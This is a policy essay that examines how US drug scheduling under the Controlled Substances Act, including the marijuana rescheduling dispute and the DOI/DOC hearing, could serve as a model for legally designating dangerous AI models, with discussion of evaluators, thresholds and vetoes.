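# Controlled substance scheduling as a model for classifying dangerous new AI systems

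## How US law puts a drug on a prohibited list

The Controlled Substances Act (CSA), which Congress passed in 1970, is the main United States law on drugs with a potential for abuse. It sorts them into five lists, called schedules. Congress wrote the first version of each schedule and set the legal consequences of being on it, but left most later additions to the executive branch. The Attorney General has the power to add a drug and has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which normally needs a scientific and medical evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first. A new drug can therefore become illegal without a new Act of Congress. Anyone drafting a law on artificial intelligence might want a similar arrangement, because the AI systems that most worry legislators have not been built yet.

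### Why the lists have to grow

Chemists can alter a banned drug faster than a legislature can ban the new version. A small change may preserve the drug's effect while taking it outside the wording of the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) describes this gap as open to both legitimate researchers and illicit manufacturers. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) tracks the new psychoactive substances that result. Its *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) lists 755 on the world market in 2024, including 118 that had never been reported before. UNODC (2026) announced that the running total passed 1,500 in August 2026. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), recorded 50 first reports in Europe in 2025, about one a week, and now monitors 1,050 substances.

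DEA has made most of the changes to the schedules since 1970, and Congress moves much more slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) lists nine statutes between 1978 and 2018 that changed the schedules or ordered the Attorney General to change them, three of which only revised the entry for coca and cocaine.

### Five schedules and three findings

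Congress wrote five packages of controls and let the Attorney General choose among them for each drug. Lawrence and Pozen (2026) point out in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* that Congress had simpler designs available. It could have banned all access to psychoactive drugs, or told an agency to work out suitable rules, which is roughly how it had dealt with car safety in 1966.

The U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024) requires DEA to make three findings to place a drug in a schedule by the ordinary route: its potential for abuse, whether it has a currently accepted medical use in the United States, and either its safety under medical supervision (for Schedule I) or the dependence it can cause (for Schedules II through V). The examples here come from DEA's *Controlled Substance Schedules*.

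| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, possibly with severe restrictions | Severe psychological or physical dependence | Oxycodone |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine |
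| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited dependence relative to III | Alprazolam (Xanax) |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited dependence relative to IV | Cough medicine with a little codeine |

Much of this scale is comparative. Alprazolam is in Schedule IV because its potential for abuse is low relative to that of the drugs in Schedule III, which are there because their potential for abuse is lower than that of heroin or oxycodone. The scale could work only because Congress included reference points from the start, such as 42 named opiates in Schedule I. Schedules for AI would also need reference points, but there is no comparable set of long-familiar dangerous systems to use.

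A drug with no accepted medical use and only a modest potential for abuse also fits none of the five schedules, because Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse and Schedules II to V all require an accepted medical use. In practice, the DEA puts any drug without an accepted medical use in Schedule I. The law professor Robert Mikos, whose work Lawrence and Pozen cite, thinks the agency should stop doing so.

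The Act has five lists, but Lawrence and Pozen see only three models of control in it: a ban with a narrow exception for research (Schedule I), access through a doctor (Schedules II to V), and the ordinary market for everything unlisted. Alcohol and tobacco are in the ordinary market because Congress exempted them by name, regardless of what DEA might have found about them.

### What listing does

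Nearly every duty and penalty in the CSA depends on a drug's schedule. Anyone who makes, distributes or dispenses a controlled substance must register with DEA, though patients need not. Registrants must count their stocks every two years, keep records of what they make, receive and sell, guard against theft, and report suspicious orders. For drugs in Schedules I and II, DEA also sets national production quotas each year. The Congressional Research Service describes the aim as a closed system, in which a registrant can account for the drug until it reaches a patient or is destroyed.

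Criminal law applies outside that system. Simple possession can bring up to a year in prison and a fine of at least $1,000. Distributing large quantities of drugs such as heroin or cocaine carries a sentence of 10 years to life, with fines of up to $10 million for a person and $50 million for an organisation.

DEA has little room to adjust these consequences for a particular drug. It claims some authority to tailor controls, but it cannot create a sixth schedule or write exceptions that Congress has not authorised. Classifying a drug therefore also means making a decision about prison terms, and a mistaken listing seriously harms the people subject to it.

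### The routes to control

A substance can come under control in six ways. Most of them require somebody to have identified it first.

Congress can schedule a drug by statute without any scientific findings, and the ban can take effect at once. In 2012, it added the stimulants mephedrone and MDPV to Schedule I by name. DEA can also schedule a drug through ordinary rulemaking, which generally takes months or years. It obtains an HHS evaluation whose scientific findings are binding, considers eight factors set by Congress, and offers a hearing before the rule becomes final. If DEA sees an imminent hazard to public safety, it can use temporary scheduling to put a substance in Schedule I for two years, with a possible third year. If the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs requires control of a drug, the Attorney General must order it without making the usual findings. Congress set a longer procedure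 for drugs that fall under the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances.

The Analogue Act of 1986 and class-wide definitions can cover drugs that no official has ever seen. Under the Analogue Act, an unlisted substance counts as a Schedule I drug if it is substantially similar to a drug in Schedule I or II and someone intends it for human consumption. Prosecutors have to prove the similarity in court, after the alleged offense. A class-wide definition is a schedule entry that describes a chemical structure and bans every substance that fits it. Congress or DEA can adopt such an entry by one of the other procedures. The 2012 statute did this for "cannabimimetic agents", meaning substances from five structural families that activate a particular cannabinoid receptor. In 2018 DEA used its temporary power to ban a class of fentanyl-related substances that includes thousands of chemicals, many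 with unknown effects. Congress extended that order several times and made the class ban permanent in July 2025.

### The AI terms

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, which developers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as better ones arrive. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or act for long periods without supervision. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, although bills that use the word define it differently. The counterpart of scheduling would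 be designation, an official decision that a particular model belongs to a legally restricted category.

Drafters of AI laws have relied heavily on training compute because officials can verify it and developers can estimate it before training begins. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Capability evaluations measure risk more directly, but they are harder to do accurately, and most cannot be run until the model exists. Chemical structure plays a role in drug law somewhat similar to that of compute in AI law. A laboratory can determine it without giving anyone the drug, but it is an imperfect guide to the drug's effects.

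### Who has proposed the comparison

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the whole structure of the CSA to AI. The closest is a footnote in which Lawrence and Pozen suggest, without naming a field, that scholars explore scheduling as a distinctive tool of regulation beyond drug policy. They blame the CSA for fuelling mass incarceration and enabling an opioid crisis, and they would take the scheduling power away from DEA. But they would keep the schedules, partly because general categories dilute the influence of particular manufacturers. That reason may also apply to AI, where a handful of companies build the leading models.

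Some AI proposals have a similar structure. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote a model bill that sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a system starts in the lowest tier if its final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the next tier is for systems with a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks.

Legal writers looking for precedents have mostly turned to models other than drug scheduling. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, suggest the Federal Select Agents Program, which keeps a database of biological agents that threaten public health and inspects the laboratories that hold them. The program closely resembles scheduling because it attaches duties to a list, but they warn that its inspections are often slow and its inspectors often not independent. They also point to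 the Food and Drug Administration's approval of generic drugs, where a manufacturer gets a lighter review by showing that its product is sufficiently similar to an approved one. The Analogue Act uses the same sort of comparison to extend a ban to drugs that resemble a banned one.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* offers the Toxic Substances Control Act as a pattern. That act has a more basic difference from the CSA, which is how it treats substances that are not listed. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any chemical not on the list counts as new, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. Under the CSA, an unlisted drug is legal unless it is an analogue. For technology that regulators do not yet understand, whether the law allows unlisted items by default probably matters more than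 any detail of the lists.

Licensing schemes also put the burden on the newcomer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models for approving frontier AI before release. Carpenter and Ezell caution in *An FDA for AI?* that simply copying drug approval would be a poor fit for the risks of frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has published an argument for regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. American law takes this approach to finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

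### Five premises

The case for borrowing the CSA's structure rests on five premises. Each has some support from drugs, and each could fail for AI.

1. Lawmakers cannot name the dangerous systems in advance. If naming means listing particular models, this is hard to dispute. Numerical definitions date quickly as well. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and ordinary commercial machines improved so fast that the Clinton administration had to keep revising the figure. But lawmakers may be able to describe a danger without naming a system. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), from a campaign group, called for a regulator that would prohibit capabilities such as unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement. If descriptions like these are precise enough to enforce, much of the need for a list goes away.

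2. An expert body can establish the facts. HHS can draw on pharmacology, and one pure sample of a molecule behaves much like another. An AI agency would depend on capability evaluations, and the premise holds only if those tests reveal what a model can do about as dependably as laboratory and clinical work reveals what a drug does.

3. A temporary power can act in time. Ordinary rulemaking often cannot. Van Arsdale and Frazier report agency estimates that run from six months to more than four years for a rule, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. DEA's emergency power requires only 30 days' notice. Whether an equivalent for AI would be quick enough depends on how soon serious harm could follow a model's completion or release.

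4. Rules about similarity or class catch the variants. Recent drug markets give some reason for doubt. In July 2025 China imposed a class-wide control on nitazenes, a family of potent synthetic opioids, and UNODC then saw detections rise for orphines, a structurally different family that includes at least one drug more potent than fentanyl. The timing does not prove that the ban caused the shift, but it is what one would expect if manufacturers had moved to the nearest legal substitute. AI developers facing a restrictive definition would have a similar incentive to build something just outside it.

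5. Listing a thing after it appears still prevents the harm. For drugs this is largely true, because somebody has to make and deliver every dose, and a late ban can still stop the later doses. A developer needs to train a model only once. If its weights are already public when officials designate it, the copies are out of their reach. PauseAI's *4 levels of AI regulation*, from a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, puts the general point as a rule: the later regulators step in along the path from hardware and training to deployment and use, the higher the risk. Officials could designate a model before its release, or even before its training, but the earlier they did so the less evidence they would have about what it can do.

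## Who finds the facts and who decides

Congress settled how HHS and DEA would share the ordinary process for scheduling drugs after an argument in 1970. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which interprets the law for the rest of the executive branch, recounts the argument in *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024). The Senate's bill left the whole decision to the Attorney General, who only had to ask health officials for "advice". House members, health officials and doctors objected that scheduling was largely a scientific and medical question, which the Justice Department lacked the expertise to answer. The House bill, which became law on this point, replaced this advice with recommendations that bind the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters, and let the health secretary block control of a drug altogether.

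### From request to final rule

Sections 811(a) and (b) of title 21 of the U.S. Code set out a single procedure for adding a drug to the schedules, moving it between them and removing it.

1. The Attorney General can start the process on his own initiative, at the request of the HHS Secretary, or in response to a petition from any interested party.
2. DEA gathers data and asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation, along with a recommendation on whether to control the drug and in which schedule.
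3. HHS answers in writing, relying mostly on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of it. The answer covers the scientific side of the Act's eight factors. HHS has "a reasonable time" to reply, with no fixed deadline.
4. If HHS recommends against control, DEA has to stop. Otherwise DEA weighs the evaluation together with its other evidence, and must begin rulemaking if the evidence for control is substantial.
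5. DEA offers a formal hearing, which works much like a trial. Parties question witnesses before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the agency and then sends it a recommendation.
6. DEA issues a final rule, with the findings that the chosen schedule requires and substantial evidence for them. A party that the rule harms can ask a federal appeals court to review it.

Adding a drug to the schedules by this route therefore requires both HHS and DEA to agree. HHS can block the addition by recommending against control, and DEA can block it by finding the evidence too weak, even if HHS recommended control. This protects drugs that are not yet scheduled, but it does much less for a drug that Congress listed in 1970, because that drug's status doesn't change until DEA acts.

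The two departments rarely reach different conclusions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed scheduling from 2020 through 2025. The Drug Report, an outlet that opposes looser marijuana rules, summarises the results in *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026). DEA had requested and considered an HHS evaluation for all 95 substances that needed one, and its decision matched the HHS recommendation in all 84 cases that had reached a final rule. This agreement could mean that DEA defers to HHS, that both departments apply the same tests, or that DEA mostly asks about drugs whose dangers are obvious.

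GAO also found that DEA had no written policies on how staff should evaluate or schedule a substance, and that FDA had none on how staff should evaluate substances or develop recommendations. FDA had never defined "potential for abuse", although every schedule depends on that phrase. Its officials said they used professional judgment.

### What "currently accepted medical use" means

The arrangement came under strain when the departments disagreed about what HHS was supposed to evaluate. They disputed the meaning of "currently accepted medical use," which Congress left undefined. A drug with such a use cannot be in Schedule I, the strictest schedule, so whoever defines the phrase largely controls which drugs can leave that schedule.

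DEA at first held that a drug without FDA approval had no accepted medical use, and it put MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I on that basis. Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist, challenged the decision. In *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that DEA could not rely on the absence of FDA approval alone. The court observed that the statute governing FDA approval does not mention "medical use", and that where Congress wanted FDA approval to be decisive under the CSA, as in the temporary scheduling provision, it said so explicitly. But the court also declined to read the CSA as letting one group of doctors decide whether a drug has an accepted medical use, and it left DEA to find another test. DEA reconsidered and put MDMA back in Schedule I in 1988.

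In 1972, campaigners petitioned to move marijuana out of Schedule I, where it had been since 1970, starting a case that lasted 22 years (Kreit, 2026, *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*). The government denied the petition three times, and each time the appeals court in Washington sent it back for more analysis. In 1989 DEA denied it again, using an eight-part test. Under three of the parts, the drug had to be generally available, and its use had to be recognised in medical reference works and by a substantial segment of doctors. The court held that a Schedule I drug could not logically meet these conditions, and sent the petition back a fourth time.

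In 1992, DEA replaced that test with a five-part test, and a drug without FDA approval must satisfy every part. The drug's chemistry must be known and reproducible, there must be adequate safety studies, adequate and well-controlled studies must prove that it works, qualified experts must accept it, and the scientific evidence must be widely available. The court accepted this version in 1994, and DEA relied on it to deny further petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016. Kreit argues that the first part alone was enough to rule out marijuana, because the plant's chemistry varies widely from strain to strain. The third part requires the kind of expensive trials that companies run to win FDA approval, and marijuana had not been through such trials.

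In October 2022 President Biden asked the two departments to review marijuana's schedule. HHS recommended Schedule III in August 2023, using its own test instead of DEA's tests. The first part of the HHS test requires that licensed practitioners have widespread current experience with a medical use, under state programmes and with the approval of the bodies that regulate medicine. HHS counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorised to recommend marijuana across 43 jurisdictions, for more than six million registered patients and at least 15 conditions. The second part requires "some credible scientific support" for at least one of those uses. HHS found enough for pain, anorexia, and nausea and vomiting, but acknowledged that no professional medical organisation recommended marijuana and one recommended against it.

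DEA's test depends on whether the research on a drug comes close to what FDA would require, while the HHS test depends mainly on whether doctors are already using the drug with their states' permission. The HHS test is easier for marijuana to pass, but it gives the states a large part in a federal decision. A drug with equally good studies but no state programme would fail it. DEA's main objection was the weight given to state decisions.

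### How far the HHS findings bind DEA

The Attorney General asked OLC to settle the matter, and its April 2024 opinion sided partly with each department. OLC agreed with HHS on the meaning of the phrase. It reasoned that "accepted" ordinarily means widely used or generally approved, so an agency cannot ignore what practitioners and their regulators do. It called DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow" and found the two-part test sufficient. It admitted some tension with the court decisions that had favoured DEA, but noted that the earlier petitioners had offered only anecdotal evidence that some doctors found marijuana useful.

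According to OLC, HHS's overall conclusion that a drug has an accepted medical use does not bind DEA, but the scientific and medical determinations underlying it do until formal rulemaking begins. After that, DEA must give those determinations "significant deference" and may not redo the scientific assessment from scratch. The word "binding" in the statute therefore covers less than it seems to, but a hearing would have little purpose if evidence given there could not change the findings.

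### From the 2024 proposal to December 2026

Attorney General Merrick Garland issued the proposed rule in May 2024. DEA did not sign it and, according to the text, had not yet determined its own view. A judge cancelled the hearing in January 2025, shortly before witnesses were due to testify, amid what Lawrence and Pozen describe as growing complaints that DEA had tried to bias it. The rule had still not advanced by 18 December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Attorney General to speed it up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (2025).

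In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) then announced an order that immediately put FDA-approved marijuana products, and those under a state medical licence, in Schedule III. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I pending a new hearing, which opened on 29 June. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page has eleven days of transcripts from the hearing.

By then DEA was arguing for the change it had resisted for decades. In its closing brief, it asked the judge to recommend Schedule III promptly (Hasse 2026, *Marijuana Rescheduling*). DEA mentioned its own pharmacologist once in that brief, while the opponents cited her 25 times in theirs. She had testified that marijuana fails every scientific test the agency uses for medical use, according to The Drug Report. DEA's lawyer also told the judge that opponents could not use the hearing to attack HHS's choice of a new standard (Law360,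 *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*). If that position holds, the hearing cannot examine the most disputed point in the case.

The GAO report caused a further delay. FDA officials had told the auditors that the two-part test was "an additional framework" and had not replaced the other methods. Opponents of rescheduling cited this statement, and the judge paused the case on 29 September. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) reports that the only outsiders DEA had admitted to the hearing were opponents of rescheduling, including the three parties that asked for the pause. In October the judge refused to hear new testimony but allowed more briefs (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*).

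*DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that the parties had filed their last briefs by 6 November and that the judge had yet to make a recommendation. DEA's list of notices for the first four days of December includes no marijuana rule, so the drug remains in two schedules at once. DEA has registered more than 900 state-licensed medical dispensaries, according to the FDA Law Blog. The agency could reject whatever the judge recommends, as it did after a DEA judge recommended moving marijuana to Schedule II in 1988.

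### Is the split worth keeping?

The case for dividing the work is much the same as in 1970. Police know about trafficking and seizures, and doctors and pharmacologists know about toxicity and treatment. An agency that arrests people for drug offences also has an interest in a longer list, so it makes sense for somebody else to have the power to refuse additions. *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (Marks, 2025) defends that design but argues that it has collapsed, with law enforcement officials taking over powers that Congress reserved for public health experts. DEA's five-part test seems a fair example, since a police agency defined what counts as sufficient medical evidence and the health department worked within that definition for three decades.

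DEA has several ways to control a process that it formally shares. It requests the evaluation, decides which outsiders take part in the hearing, and writes the final rule. It can also delay the process. The current marijuana case began more than four years ago at a president's request, and a second president has since ordered the government to speed it up.

Those two presidents arguably did more to change DEA's position than the binding clause in section 811(b) did. HHS and DEA both answer to the White House. When the White House wanted a different result, HHS adopted a new test, the Attorney General bypassed DEA, and DEA eventually reversed its position. Supporters of rescheduling may welcome this, but it makes the division of powers look weaker than the statute suggests. A president who wanted the opposite result could presumably apply the same pressure.

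Kreit argues that the end of Chevron deference, combined with the open split between HHS and DEA, will probably force DEA to abandon its long-standing approach. Under Chevron, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so the judges who accepted DEA's five-part test in 1994 asked only whether it was a reasonable reading of the statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024. Kreit also thinks HHS's factual findings could help campaigners press for a schedule lower than III. But courts no longer have to defer to either agency's definition, and a judge could find fault with both.

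Lawrence and Pozen would go further and end DEA's scheduling authority. They want politically accountable officials to make the decisions, after hearings that include public health researchers and people who use or prescribe the drug. They reject a panel of insulated experts, the usual remedy for fear of industry capture. Experts can predict some of a drug's risks and benefits for some users, they argue, but no discipline can settle how much a society should value pleasure, relief or sobriety. They would also add schedules for legal nonmedical use. Lawrence was a senior adviser at DEA in 2022 and 2023.

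Their argument about values applies to AI up to a point. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a factual question, although possibly a hard one. How much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research is a value judgment, and evaluators' technical skill gives them no special authority to make it.

### An HHS for AI

An AI version of this procedure would need a body to do what HHS does. HHS had a head start because FDA already employed pharmacologists and had the power to demand data from drug companies. An AI evaluator would need staff who can test frontier models, enough computing power to test them properly, and a legal right to examine models before release. Without the legal right, the staff and computing power would be of limited use. Police can seize a street drug, and a competent laboratory can analyse it without its maker's help, but the developer of an unreleased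 model usually has the only copies of the weights. The evaluator would depend on the developer for access and for assurance that the version it tests is the one customers will get.

The EU's AI Act has a scientific panel, and the proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar includes an advisory board. A purely advisory body is closer to the Senate's 1970 bill than to the system Congress enacted. To act as a check, the evaluator would need findings that the enforcement agency cannot disregard, and probably a budget and leadership outside that agency's control. It should also be able to start proceedings itself, as the HHS Secretary can, so that the enforcement agency cannot avoid an unwelcome finding by never asking for one.

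The law would then have to specify which findings are binding. Suppose the evaluator reports that a model, given a week and ordinary tools, broke into 12 of 20 well-defended test networks. There is a good case for making that measurement binding unless someone shows that the test was faulty. Whether 12 out of 20 makes the model "dangerous" depends on where the threshold is set. HHS and DEA had their worst disagreement over a threshold of this sort. Both could count the doctors and read the studies, but they differed on how much was enough. An AI statute could set the threshold itself or name the body that sets it. If it did neither, each agency would probably write its own definition, and a court would choose between them years later.

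OLC's rule that findings stop binding once rulemaking begins would also need some thought. Unlike results about a molecule, which stay true for a long time, results about a model can go out of date when someone gives it better tools or trains it further. A finding should therefore name the version and conditions it covers, and it should be possible to reopen it when there is new evidence. But if findings lapse too easily, an enforcement agency that dislikes one can wait for it to expire.

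### When the all-clear is wrong

The hardest choice is whether a finding of "not dangerous" should block designation, as an HHS recommendation against control does for drugs. A veto would protect developers, researchers and users from an agency that restricts models out of excessive caution or under political pressure. This protection is important if designation carries criminal penalties like the CSA's. However, a veto would also let one mistaken evaluation keep a dangerous model unrestricted.

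If HHS recommends against controlling a new sedative and people then start dying from it, DEA can send HHS the new evidence and ask again. The Attorney General can also use temporary scheduling, which does not require HHS's agreement, and Congress can add the drug by name. Some people die in the meantime, but control still stops later doses. However, the OLC opinion notes that temporary scheduling is not available for a drug that has FDA approval or an FDA exemption. An AI law that copied this exception might remove the emergency power for the very models that the evaluator had wrongly cleared.

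Suppose an evaluator clears a model in March, and the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. In June, outside researchers find that a small amount of extra training gives the model a dangerous ability that the evaluator missed. The evaluator withdraws its finding, the agency designates the model, and the developer can cut off access the same day, which corrects most of the mistake. If the developer had published the weights in April, the agency could still act against companies that host or sell the model, but it could not recall the copies.

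Whether the evaluator should have a veto over restriction depends on how often the models it clears are dangerous and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let C be the harm from restricting a harmless model, H the harm from leaving a dangerous one unrestricted, and p the probability that a model the evaluator has cleared is dangerous. Restriction is better when pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H). If H is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. If H is 999 times C, it is 0.1%, and a veto makes sense only if the evaluator is right about at least 999 of every 1,000 models it clears. These ratios are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but H is surely larger when the weights are public.

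The calculation does not mean the enforcement agency should be free to ignore the evaluator. If the agency has no information that the evaluator lacks, it can only override the evaluator by guessing. But it might sometimes know more, for example from incident reports, intelligence or a whistleblower at the company. A reasonable compromise would let the agency override an all-clear only if it publishes a summary of such evidence, sends the full evidence to the evaluator, and accepts quick court review.

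An evaluator may report finding no dangerous ability after thorough testing, or after only two weeks with poor access. The CSA treats these cases alike, because a drug stays legal until the government has enough evidence to control it. An AI evaluator should be able to report that it cannot tell, and that answer should not block restrictions on the model. Congress could then reserve the evaluator's veto for a positive finding of safety on a model whose weights stay with the developer, and have the veto expire after a fixed period. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would not get this protection, which would hurt open research.

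## What must be shown before a drug is listed, and what could be shown about an AI system

Before DEA can schedule a drug by the ordinary route, it and HHS have to consider eight factors. Section 811(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lists them:

1. The drug's potential for abuse, by itself or compared with other drugs.
2. Any evidence about its pharmacology, meaning how it acts on the body.
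3. The state of scientific knowledge about it.
4. Its history and current pattern of abuse.
5. How widespread, long-lasting and significant the abuse is.
6. Any risk to public health.
7. Its dependence liability, meaning how likely users are to develop a physical or psychological need for it.
8. Whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled drug, meaning the main chemical from which manufacturers make one.

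HHS evaluates factors 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the scientific side of the other three, and relies on DEA for police data. Congress did not weight the factors or set a minimum for any of them, so a drug can be placed in Schedule I with no evidence on some factors.

Pharmacology, dependence and precursor status (factors 2, 7 and 8) mainly help to predict what harm a drug is likely to do, given its chemistry and its effects on the body. Factors 4 and 5 concern what people have already done with it. Potential for abuse (factor 1) and risk to public health (factor 6) can rest on prediction, on the record, or on both. DEA can show potential for abuse, for example, with evidence that people abuse the drug or that it acts like a drug people abuse. Factor 3 is the state of scientific knowledge about the drug.

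A new drug has almost no record, so the case for controlling it depends on prediction. An AI law written for systems that do not exist yet would also depend on prediction, and it would need predictive tests at least as good as those for drugs.

### Predicting abuse

At a six-day DEA hearing in November 2024 on two synthetic hallucinogens, DOI and DOC, lawyers cross-examined experts on several of the drug tests. The administrative law judge, Paul Soeffing, set out the testimony in *Recommended Rulings, Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Decision* (2025).

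Receptor binding is usually the quickest test. Researchers measure whether a compound attaches to a particular receptor and activates it. LSD and similar hallucinogens work by activating the serotonin 2A receptor, and so do DOI and DOC. Activating this receptor is good evidence that a compound will affect the mind, but it isn't conclusive, because some drugs activate it without being psychedelic.

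Drug discrimination studies test whether a compound feels to an animal like a drug it already knows. Researchers train a rat to press one lever after a dose of LSD and another after a dose of salt water, and then give it the new compound. They call the result full substitution if more than 80% of the rat's presses are on the LSD lever, and partial substitution if between 40% and 80% are. DOI and DOC both fully substituted for LSD. However, the test can produce false positives. Mario de la Fuente Revenga, a pharmacologist who testified against DEA's proposal, said that 5-hydroxytryptophan, a supplement that is not psychoactive, can also substitute for LSD.

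Self-administration studies test whether an animal will work to get another dose. Animals do this readily for cocaine but rarely for hallucinogens that act on the serotonin 2A receptor. DEA's pharmacologist, Theresa Carbonaro, told the hearing that the test "doesn't work" for this class, so the lack of self-administration did not affect her conclusion. Her view is reasonable, since people take LSD even though rats will not work for it. But one of the standard tests could therefore hardly have helped to clear DOI.

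Human abuse-potential studies come closest to measuring what the law is concerned with. Researchers recruit people who already use similar drugs for pleasure and give them the new drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse without saying which is which. The participants then rate how much they like each one. Carbonaro worked on a 20-person trial of this general sort at Johns Hopkins, which compared psilocybin with dextromethorphan, a cough medicine ingredient that causes hallucinations at high doses and that Congress left off the original schedules.

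Nobody can study a drug in people until there is reason to think it is safe enough to give them. In practice, the best evidence therefore exists mostly for drugs that a company hopes to sell. When a company applies for approval of a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogen that appears to have abuse potential, HHS must tell the Attorney General. Nobody had run a clinical trial of DOI or DOC, so the experts had only laboratory and animal results to argue about.

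### Recording harm

Police seizures are the main record of a new drug's spread. The National Forensic Laboratory Information System (NFLIS), which DEA runs, collects test results from federal, state and local laboratories. GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026) reports that each level of government has laboratories that can analyse new street drugs. But Carbonaro explained that reporting to NFLIS is voluntary and that not all laboratories have the reference sample needed to identify an uncontrolled drug. A low count can mean that a drug is rare or that few laboratories can recognise it.

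Records of overdose deaths have a similar weakness, because a toxicologist may not test for a drug nobody expected. Poison centres hear about cases sooner, through calls from the public and hospitals, but callers often know only what a dealer told them. In the DOI case, both sides agreed that without chemical analysis, nobody can tell whether a drug sold on the street as DOI is DOI.

### DOI and DOC

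DOI is much more important in laboratories than on the street. Neuroscientists use it to study serotonin, and more than 1,200 published papers rely on it, according to Psychedelics Today's *Robert Rush* (2026), an interview with the lawyer for one of the researchers in the case. It is stable and easy to buy, and it stays in a mouse's brain for about as long as a human psychedelic experience lasts. DOC, a close chemical relative, has a worse record. Reports link it, alone or with other drugs, to seizures, organ failure and death. In 2020 a United Nations commission added it to the strictest schedule of the 1971 convention.

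DEA proposed in December 2023 to put both drugs in Schedule I. Opponents included the neuroscientist Raul Ramos and the campaign group Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), who set out their case in *Joint Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025). Before the hearing, the parties agreed that the medical literature contained no account of anyone taking DOI and no reports of deaths or distressing reactions from it.

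Soeffing nevertheless recommended Schedule I for both drugs on 20 June 2025. To decide whether they had a potential for abuse, he used four considerations from the CSA's legislative history:

- Are people taking the drug in amounts that endanger themselves or others? He found that they were, citing police encounters and users' reports.
- Are people diverting it from legitimate medical channels? He treated this as neutral, because an unapproved drug has no such channels.
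- Are people taking it on their own initiative instead of on a doctor's advice? He found that they were. This follows for any unapproved drug that somebody takes.
- Does it act so much like a listed drug that people will probably abuse it in the same way? He found that it does, and the opponents' own witnesses accepted much of the comparison with LSD.

The finding on DOI's risk to public health also depended on its resemblance to DOC. Soeffing had evidence that DOC harms people, and reasoned that DOI, which has a similar structure, would probably do the same. He found that factors 1 to 7 all supported control and that the eighth did not apply.

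There was little evidence of actual abuse. NFLIS had records of at least 830 police encounters with one or both drugs since 2005, roughly 40 a year, across at least 39 states. De la Fuente Revenga testified that the DOI cases peaked in 2009, fell sharply and then disappeared. Carbonaro said that no particular number of encounters was necessary, that some drugs had entered Schedule I with one or none, and that she would treat any evidence of abuse as significant.

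Soeffing criticised an opposing expert for calling the numbers low without comparing them to those for other Schedule I hallucinogens. He acknowledged that Carbonaro hadn't made that comparison either, but he counted its absence only against the government's opponents, even though the government had the burden of proof.

Schedule I requires a *high* potential for abuse, a phrase that Kreit notes the CSA does not define. Soeffing went through the same four considerations, reached the same results, and this time concluded that the potential was high. He identified no extra evidence to distinguish a high potential from an ordinary one. The other two Schedule I findings required little argument. Without clinical trials, DOI could not pass DEA's test for accepted medical use, and he found that without an accepted use, it could not have accepted safety under medical supervision. On this reasoning,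 a compound that nobody has studied in patients belongs in Schedule I if it acts like a listed drug and some people appear to be taking it.

This result can reasonably be defended. DOI is almost certainly a powerful hallucinogen, its close relative has hurt people, and a rule that made officials wait for deaths would be bad. In Soeffing's view, the United States also had to control DOC to meet its obligations under the 1971 convention, but that argument did not extend to DOI.

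The researchers objected to both the evidence and the cost. Alaina Jaster, a pharmacologist who testified for two days, complained in SSDP's *On World Psychedelics Day, DEA Attempts to Silence Science* that the decision seemed "to reflect a very different reality" from the hearing. She pointed to the facts the parties had agreed on. Rush says some of the DEA's evidence of use was joking Reddit posts.

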